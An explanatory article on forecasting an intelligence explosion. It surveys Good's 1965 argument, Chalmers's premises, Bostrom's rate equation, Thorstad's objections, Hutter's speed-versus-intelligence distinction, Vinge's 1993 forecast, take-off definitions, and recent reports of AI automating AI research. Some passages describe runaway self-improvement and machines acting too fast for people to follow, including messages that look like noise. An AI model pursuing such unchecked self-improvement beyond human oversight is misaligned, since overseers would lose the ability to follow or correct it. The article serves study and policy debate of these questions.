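# Can a sudden intelligence explosion be predicted? Take-off, evolutionary transition and the forecasts made so far

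## What an intelligence explosion is and what predicting one would mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until their abilities far exceed human level. The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965. Later writers added the terms "take-off", for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, and "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite at a finite time, but futurists use the word loosely for the explosion itself or for the limit of what anyone can foresee. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, alignment researchers have mostly stopped using the word because people meant such different things by it.

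### The feedback loop

An AI company employs researchers who write code, run experiments and work out how to train the next model. If the current model can do part of that work, the company in effect has more researchers. The larger workforce builds a better model, which does a larger part of the work on its successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term very broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. A company can therefore have recursive self-improvement in this sense without an intelligence explosion.

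Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of how well Claude can speed up AI training code. Anthropic gives each new version of Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the starting speed, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training runs. Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

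*Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that, by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But people still set the priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that the automated workforce could be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and in one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. The estimate divides the first number by the second, and assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers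 would cost no more to run than present ones.

Several things can slow this loop. Ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and training needs data. Some tasks may resist automation for a long time, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever its designers are. An explosion requires the gains from each turn of the loop to outweigh these constraints. An expert workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, started from a disagreement on this point. Some observers see AI's growing part in AI research as leading to rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

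### Take-off and evolutionary transition

The word "take-off" suggests a machine, or the project that owns it, pulling further and further ahead of everyone else while humans stay the same. Someone who thinks in these terms will track how quickly the best systems improve and who holds the lead.

A second tradition starts from biology. A major evolutionary transition is a change in which separate units become parts of a larger unit that evolves as a whole. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the idea its standard form in 1995. Mitochondria, which supply energy in the cells of animals and plants, descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside another cell, and neither partner can now reproduce without the other. Much later, single cells joined into bodies in which only a few cells give rise to offspring. On this view of AI, people, machines and institutions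 are the existing parts, and a new level of organisation forms out of them without any one of them having to pull ahead of the rest. The signs to look for are a deepening division of labour and parts that can no longer function alone, but neither has an obvious timescale. The two descriptions can both be true, since a fast take-off could happen during a slow transition.

Some writers call either change a "phase transition", the physics term for a change in the state of matter, such as boiling. When water is heated in a pan at sea level, its temperature rises steadily to 100 °C, where it turns to vapour with some 1,600 times the volume. A small change in one controllable quantity produces a large change in the whole. Applied to history, the term suggests that steady growth in a cause can produce an abrupt change of kind. But physicists know the boiling point of water because they have boiled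 it many times and have a theory of how its molecules interact. For AI, there is no agreed equivalent of temperature and no measured threshold, and nobody can repeat the experiment.

### Fast, slow, local and distributed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by AI Impacts, classifies take-offs by duration. He calls a take-off slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. His scheme does not specify when a take-off starts or ends.

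Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a sharper test in 2018. He calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if not. Even a slow take-off would be much faster than current growth. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes over twenty years to double, whereas doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. A slow take-off in this sense would rank as moderate on Bostrom's scale, and Christiano expects it to end in extremely rapid growth.

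Under this test, a small difference in a steady growth rate can decide whether a take-off counts as slow or fast, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows with simple arithmetic. Suppose that world output is the sum of what humans and AI produce, and that AI output triples every year. Output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to three times that amount, so that the total rises from 2 to 4. Over the preceding four years the total went from just over 1 to 2, and ordinary human growth adds enough to make that a full doubling, so the take-off barely counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the total grows by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and the take-off counts as fast. AI output grows smoothly in both cases, so a fast take-off in Christiano's sense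 need not involve a sudden jump in what AI can do. Some writers therefore use a separate pair of terms, continuous and discontinuous, for whether such a jump occurs. Output may also be the wrong thing to measure, since AI could pass a point of no return before its effects appear in economic statistics.

Take-offs can differ in how widely progress is shared as well as in speed. In a local take-off, one project improves its own systems until it is far ahead of the rest of the world. In a distributed take-off, many firms and countries advance together, trading with and copying one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that take-off would be local, and the economist Robin Hanson that it would be distributed, though according to AISafety.info both expect very fast change eventually.

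### What a forecast can state

A forecast may be about whether an explosion happens, when it happens, how fast it goes or what follows. People often treat these as one question, but being right about one is weak evidence of being right about the others.

A 2023 survey asked machine-learning researchers how likely they thought a feedback loop was in which AI does most research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% of respondents put the chance at one half or higher. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) mostly discusses the consequences, which would include a century of technological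 progress in a few years, new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

The tenfold figure is a conditional forecast. It holds if AI does all the research, if research effort keeps producing as much progress as past data suggest, and if no other bottleneck appears. An unconditional forecast must also put a probability on those conditions. Someone who gives full automation by 2035 a 60% chance, and an explosion after it a 50% chance, should put the chance of an explosion by that route at 30%. Conditional forecasts are safer to make and harder to prove wrong, because they go untested if the condition is never met. They can still be more useful. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, want forecasters to ask how timelines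 would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance cannot tell whether any action would change that chance.

A forecast can give a single date or a probability distribution over many years. A single date is clearly wrong if it passes without the event, but a forecaster who gave the event a 30% chance by 2030 has not been refuted if 2031 arrives without it. Christiano, the best-known defender of slow take-off, still gives a fast one about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Testing such probabilities requires many forecasts made by the same method whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues find that this field has practically none.

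Readers often treat the median of a distribution as a date, which makes the forecast look firmer than it is. The 2023 survey's median for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median from a survey taken one year before. Its median for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116. Answers also varied by ten to fifteen years depending on how the same question was worded. Both medians concern the arrival of very capable machines, which is at most a precondition for an intelligence explosion.

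### Three curves that start alike

Many forecasts extend a curve, so their results depend heavily on the type of curve. The three usual types differ in how the percentage growth rate changes as the quantity grows. In exponential growth the rate stays constant. In hyperbolic growth it rises, fast enough that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In S-shaped growth it falls as the quantity nears a ceiling. The table shows one curve of each type, all starting at 100 and reaching 200 in year 10.

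| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 141 | 133 | 145 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 283 | 400 | 261 |
| 19 | 373 | 2,000 | 309 |
| 20 | 400 | infinite | 320 |
| 30 | 800 | no value | 413 |

If *t* is the year, the exponential is 100 × 2^(*t*/10), the hyperbola is 2,000/(20 − *t*), and the S-curve, which has a ceiling of 500, is 500/(1 + 4 × 0.375^(*t*/10)). The exponential doubles every ten years, while the hyperbola takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half.

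In year 5 the highest value is only 9% above the lowest. An observer whose measurements are off by a tenth could not tell the curves apart during the first ten years, but by year 19 the hyperbola is more than five times as high as the exponential. According to Ord, the exponential and the S-curve look alike early on because the S-curve's equation is the exponential's with a braking term added, and that term has little effect while the quantity is far below its ceiling. If the ceiling in the table were 50,000 instead of 500, the S-curve would reach 794 in year 30, compared with 800 for the exponential. The hyperbola's extra acceleration is also slight until the quantity has grown a good deal. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, as the hyperbola does in year 20. A hyperbola is still a useful model if it fits for a while, and it climbs so steeply that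 even a short period can cover an enormous range of capability.

This problem has already come up with real data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. It was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR interprets this growth as exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to the same data, on the hypothesis that the basic abilities of language models had levelled off and that adding step-by-step reasoning had kept the total rising for a time. Chan and colleagues note that the doubling time fell from about seven months to about three from 2024 on. Hyperbolic growth would shorten the doubling time, but so would a single switch from one exponential to a steeper one. Even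 the data points depend on the choice of statistical model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's results and finds that an alternative model predicts the systems' successes better overall than the baseline method. Anthropic acknowledges that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, but reported in June 2026 that it had not yet seen the curve bend, which is evidence against an early ceiling but has little bearing on whether there is a high one.

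### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, Bradley Olson of Axios reported that leading researchers and executives thought governments were unprepared for an intelligence explosion (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). Their warning came in a paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

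They expect AI to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. Their evidence includes a report from Anthropic that its systems finished 1% of such work on their own in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people supervising only in broad terms. They ask governments to develop ways to pace this automation, to require companies to report on it, and to prepare for its effects in advance, since an explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking.

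The paper is more cautious than the headlines on the central question. It describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. According to the paper, the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. It also says that nobody has yet settled exactly what would count as the start of one.

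## Good's argument of 1965 and its philosophical versions

In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists this remark among the forerunners of the intelligence explosion idea. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

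The steps before "unquestionably" are nearly true by definition. A machine that beats humans at all intellectual work also beats them at design. If humans built it and it can improve on their best design, it can build something better than itself. If a more intelligent machine is always a better designer, its successor can do the same, and so on. Each machine is then better than the last, but the series can rise forever without passing a ceiling, as 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on stay below 2. To get an explosion, Good also had to assume, and did so without argument, that the improvements do not shrink too quickly.

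Good's prediction is conditional on somebody building the first ultraintelligent machine, which he separately thought "more probable than not" to happen in the twentieth century. That date was wrong, but the conditional prediction remains untested. The argument also implies no particular speed or limit. It would apply equally well whether each generation of machines took a day or thirty years, and whether improvement stopped just above human level or far beyond it. Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would use, but he expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's leading AI systems.

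### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that a critic could say exactly which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

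1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument carries the qualification "absent defeaters". He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so the forecast is very loose. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

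He has two main reasons to expect AI at all. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain more accurately would not produce more intelligence than the brain has. Machine learning is a better candidate, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. To reject this step, a critic would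 have to hold that human intelligence is at or near the limit of what is possible, or of what humans can build.

Chalmers uses Good's loop for the step from AI+ to AI++. He makes its missing assumption explicit and calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the best machine people can build is 10% more intelligent than they are, it can design a system at least 10% better than the best they can design. Since the machine is itself the best they can design, it can improve on itself by at least 10%, and the same reasoning applies to each new system.

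Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible because small differences between people can have large effects. Turing, for example, helped to design the computer, and the average person designs nothing comparable. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

He also lists the ways an explosion might fail to happen. Structural obstacles would make the reasoning fail: intelligence may have an upper limit close to the human level, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish. Correlation obstacles would make the explosion uninteresting, for instance if programming ability improved greatly but the ability to solve scientific or social problems did not. Defeaters are circumstances in which systems could build better successors but do not. They include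 wars, accidents, shortages of energy or money, and decisions by people or machines not to continue.

Chalmers considers such decisions the most likely obstacle. If governments controlled the pace of automation in AI research, as Chan and colleagues urge, there might be no explosion, yet every premise would still hold. The argument is of limited use as a forecast because it includes no estimate of how likely people are to go ahead.

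Some critics, including the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, doubt that general intelligence is a coherent quantity. Chalmers replies that the argument works for any ability, as long as gains in it bring proportionate gains in the ability to create systems that have it. He suggests programming as an example.

### Ten per cent gains and shrinking gains

Suppose that people stand at 100 on some scale of intelligence and build a machine at 110. The table shows three ways the series could continue. In one, every generation gains 10% on the last. In another, the gain is 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on). In the last column, the gain halves each time, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns.

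| Generation | Constant 10% | 10% divided by generation number | 10%, halving each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 119 | 118 |
| 10 | 259 | 133 | 121 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 156 | 121 |
| 100 | 1,378,061 | 167 | 121 |

With constant gains, the machines pass a hundred times the human level in generation 49. With halving gains, they never exceed about 1.21 times the human level. The middle series has no ceiling, but it would take some 60 billion billion generations to reach a hundred times the human level, so in practice it levels off too.

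Intelligence grows without limit if the percentage gains from each generation add up to infinity, and levels off if they add up to a finite number. Gains that start at 10% and halve with each generation, for example, add up to 20%. As with exponential and S-shaped curves, an observer could learn little from the first few generations about whether growth would level off.

The table contains no dates. If every generation takes two years, constant 10% gains need 98 years to reach a hundredfold, which few people would call an explosion. Chalmers also considers a case in which each machine runs twice as fast as the one that built it. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. At that pace, the series in which the gains halve would also finish in four years, with machines that think enormously faster than people but only about 21%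 better. According to Ord, the time each turn of the loop takes is a neglected parameter.

### Bostrom's rate equation

Bostrom, who had already commented on Vernor Vinge's singularity forecast in 1998, put time into the argument. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence and *t* is time. *O* is optimisation power, the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. This effort can come from the system itself, the project's staff or anyone else in the world whose work is useful. *R* is recalcitrance, the amount of this effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Recalcitrance tends to rise as designers use up the easy improvements, but it can also fall. For example, a jigsaw puzzle gets harder once the edges are done and easier again when few pieces remain.

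Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its quantities. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, says the equation is true by definition. If a system improves slowly despite great effort, its recalcitrance must have been high, so no observation could contradict the equation. Any forecast has to come from assumptions about how *O* and *R* change.

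Bostrom's main assumption about *O* concerns the crossover, his term for the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. The reading-group post shows how weak the feedback can be before the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast.

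After the crossover, effort grows with intelligence, and the outcome depends on recalcitrance (*R*). If *R* stays constant and the system supplies all the effort, intelligence grows exponentially. Exponential growth can still be slow. At 3% a year, a thousandfold increase takes more than 230 years.

If *R* falls as intelligence rises, growth can be hyperbolic. In Bostrom's illustration, people working at a constant rate double a system's capability every 18 months. Since each doubling adds more capability than the last for the same effort, *R* must be falling in inverse proportion to *I*. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals the people's and keeps growing. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, capability has grown a thousandfold 17.9 months after the crossover, and the curve reaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom offers this as only one of many possible trajectories and expects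 physical limits to stop the growth before it becomes infinite.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) calculates that if recalcitrance (*R*) rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out and growth is only linear. Benthall accuses Bostrom of overlooking rising recalcitrance, but Bostrom does mention it. He argues that a fast take-off is possible even with moderately rising recalcitrance if effort grows quickly enough, though he gives no numbers for effort or recalcitrance.

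Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance around human level rests largely on unused resources that a sufficiently capable machine could exploit. A system that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Its owners could also buy more hardware and run many copies. Commenters in the reading group doubted that such resources would still be unused by then, since a project would exploit cheap hardware and available text on the way to human level. They were right about text, because companies trained language models on much of the internet while the models were still far below human experts. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate take-off was more likely than a slow one, but admitted that the shape of the recalcitrance curve was not well known.

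### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad concentrates on these growth assumptions. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that there is good reason to expect exponential or faster growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

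Thorstad's first reason is that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity with more people and money. He thinks the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers, so machines would face it too. If so, gains shrink from one generation to the next and the proportionality thesis eventually fails.

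The best reply is that research effort also grows in an explosion. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled every two years, growing about three million times, while research effort rose roughly eighteenfold. If the chips had done the research themselves, and effort had risen in step with their transistor counts, effort would have grown far faster than the difficulty and the doublings would have come faster and faster. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on how fast effort grows compared with difficulty, which economists have since tried to measure for AI software.

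The reply assumes that more computing power means proportionately more research. *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post presenting a paper co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, defends this assumption. A sceptical commenter expects a company staffed by copies of one engineer, Ava, to share all her blind spots. The post answers that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring humans has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. Both points seem right, and a thought experiment cannot settle which matters more with millions of copies.

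Thorstad also uses the history of chips against Bostrom's 18-month illustration, which assumed roughly constant effort, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. The eighteen-fold rise in the effort behind each doubling does not show this by itself, because each doubling also added twice as many transistors as the last. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, and the effort per added transistor fell more than a hundred-thousand-fold. Thorstad's conclusion also requires that intelligence grow much more slowly than hardware.

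In support, he notes that the number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

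But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point lead multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. The measure that matters for an explosion is how much AI research a system can do.

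Thorstad challenged his opponents to name any plausible metric that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon for software tasks is now a reasonable candidate. It meets his challenge only partly, because companies greatly increased their use of computing power while the time horizon was growing, and the length of a software task is at best a rough guide to research ability.

Bottlenecks are another obstacle, because the slowest steps limit how much a process can speed up. If the steps that take up nine tenths of a process's time become instantaneous and the rest cannot speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong objection to a take-off within minutes or days, but a much weaker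 one to Chalmers, who allows decades for each step. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of research into one, and a better method sometimes makes a slow step unnecessary.

Physical limits would stop the growth at some point. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom and are hard to cool, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These constraints rule out infinite intelligence, which neither Chalmers nor Bostrom predicts, but they would rule out superintelligence only if they took effect close to the human level, and there is little sign of that. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, and that signals in the brain travel at no more than 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million.

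Thorstad's most effective objection is the lack of evidence. Chalmers supports a claim about many generations of machines with one comparison, between Turing and an average person. The comparison comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Bostrom's examples are a machine that reads a whole library and one that runs on better hardware. Such a machine would certainly improve, but these examples don't show that it would keep improving through several orders of magnitude.

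Defenders can argue for a weaker version of the hypothesis, which *Rebooting the singularity* argues is much easier to support than the strong version and nearly as worrying for AI safety. In the table above, proportionality has to hold for 49 generations rather than indefinitely. That is still a long way to extrapolate, and neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had measurements to justify it. Thorstad claims only that an explosion deserves little confidence until someone produces better evidence, not that it is impossible.

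### Thinking faster and thinking better

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter agrees with most of what Chalmers says but thinks Chalmers never explains what it would mean for intelligence to explode. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion. If two programs give the same answers and one is faster, the faster one is not obviously more intelligent.

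Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs in a virtual world. If the whole world speeds up evenly, its inhabitants notice only that events outside seem to slow down. If only the programs speed up, each has more time to think between observations and should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. Benthall makes a similar point about prediction. A machine can calculate faster and more accurately by rewriting its own code, but it has to get new data from the world. This limits what self-modification alone can do, but leaves open how much more a better mind could learn from the data people already have.

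Intelligence may also have a maximum. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a perfect player, however fast they think. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though no feasible computer could work it out in full. Hutter helped develop a formal measure that scores every possible agent between 0 and 1 by how well it achieves goals across all computable environments. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no real computer can run it.

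Suppose that a program's score rises steadily towards 1. This scale shows no explosion. On the scale 1/(1 − score), the same program goes from 2 at a score of 0.5 to 100 at 0.99, and to infinity at 1, even though its behaviour is identical. Hutter finds the first scale more natural for chess, but he leaves open whether small differences near the top might decide which agents survive in a competitive world. He doubts that humans are already near the maximum, though he cannot rule it out.

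An outside observer would at first see the machines getting faster, and perhaps more intelligent up to a point. Later the machines would act too quickly to follow. People might record them and study the recordings in slow motion, but they would fall further behind until they could measure only crude physical quantities. The machines' messages might look like random noise, as perfectly compressed information does. If the machines kept rebuilding a fixed amount of matter into better computers, the process might resemble a black hole seen from a safe distance. If they kept converting more matter, people would have to compete with them for resources. Hutter doubts that people in either position could still recognise an intelligence explosion in what they saw.

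But his virtual society is almost sealed off from the rest of the world, whereas AI companies sell products, publish results and buy chips and electricity from outsiders. A forecaster could therefore define an explosion by its visible effects, such as the time between generations of systems, and people could check that forecast even if they no longer understood how the systems worked.

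## Vinge's forecast of 1993 and the dispute over what lies beyond it

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, set a new date for Good's intelligence explosion and claimed that nobody could foresee much of what would follow it. He first published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and set it out at length ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

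### Four routes and one range of dates

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in four ways. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network might wake up together with its users. The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the person counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one has to work. But he also said the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a lack of progress in hardware could have blocked all three.

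Vinge called the improvement of human minds through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely an easier route than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. So far AI has advanced much further than direct links between brains and computers.

In 1993 Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

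His main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. Most participants in a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines expected hardware to match the brain between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes 20 years and a factor of ten billion takes 66, so on the most pessimistic view the hardware would not be ready until about 2058. Vinge also expected the software to need many false starts, and so to arrive only once computers were substantially more powerful than brains. Yet his forecast covers almost the same years as the majority's forecast for hardware alone, which leaves very little time for the software.

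The thirty years ended in 2023. It is hard to judge whether people had the "means" to create superhuman intelligence by then, since nobody knows what means are sufficient until somebody succeeds. The 2030 limit is easier to check, and in late 2026 it was still about four years away. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same range and described the event as the arrival of creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". No AI system had met that standard by late 2026, and people still set the priorities even in AI research.

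Still, Vinge's range has held up better than Good's date, and according to the forecast by Chan and colleagues it could still prove correct. If superhuman AI arrives by 2030, that will be only weak evidence for Vinge's method, because he could not have predicted from a hardware trend how long the software would take.

Vinge also predicted that if the singularity is possible, it will happen, because a government that banned an advance in automation would only ensure that a rival got it first. Chalmers, by contrast, later thought that the most likely obstacle was a decision not to go ahead.

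### Why the old models should fail

Vinge defined the singularity as a point where people must discard their models and "a new reality rules". He borrowed the word from mathematics and general relativity, where it can mean a place at which a smooth, simple model stops working. In his 1998 replies to critics, he stressed that he did not expect anything to become infinite. John von Neumann had used the word by the 1950s for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technological progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential.

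Vinge argued for a rapid change by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals. People can imagine the results of an action first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that run such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, including progress in building their successors. Vinge expected the triggering event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, who might have thought they were only adjusting a few parameters.

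Vinge's argument for unpredictability depends more on the quality of a mind than on its speed. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and doubted that even a thousand years of thinking would give a dog any human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would be better as well as faster. Hutter later drew a similar distinction between an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought that human ideas of good and evil might not apply to them, because those ideas assume separate and lasting selves.

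A forecaster can accept all this and still predict when the singularity will come, because the difficulty begins only once superhuman minds exist. But if nobody can predict what those minds will do, nobody can draw a smooth curve of technological progress through the decades after they arrive. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguishes three schools of thought about the singularity and notes that their strong claims tend to contradict each other.

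Unpredictability is also different from suddenness. Sandberg (2009), reviewing definitions and models of the singularity, lists the prediction horizon separately from the phase transition. A sudden change can still be predictable, as when a thermometer shows that water is about to boil.

### Bostrom's three claims

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to organise a more critical debate about Vinge's idea. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Good was invited but did not contribute. Vinge replied to the comments, and a two-week discussion followed on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

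In his comment, Bostrom separated three claims that people had made under the name "singularity":

- Verticality: technological progress becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: people create an intelligence greater than their own.
- Unpredictability: beyond a certain point, nobody can predict anything much.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but people could still predict a good deal, would there have been a singularity? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but anyone who wants to score the forecast has to answer it. A year earlier, in *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had pointed out that a definition based on unpredictability makes the singularity depend on the observer. It would not happen for someone who could make a meaningful prediction about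 the future of intelligence, even if computing power exploded.

Bostrom thought the first two claims could be true and the third false, and gave examples of what people could still predict. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour. Since people would build the first superintelligence, they could influence its values. A being with very advanced technology could make the world match those values, so a forecaster might need only a short list of the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time. Each value would define an end state that the world would move towards.

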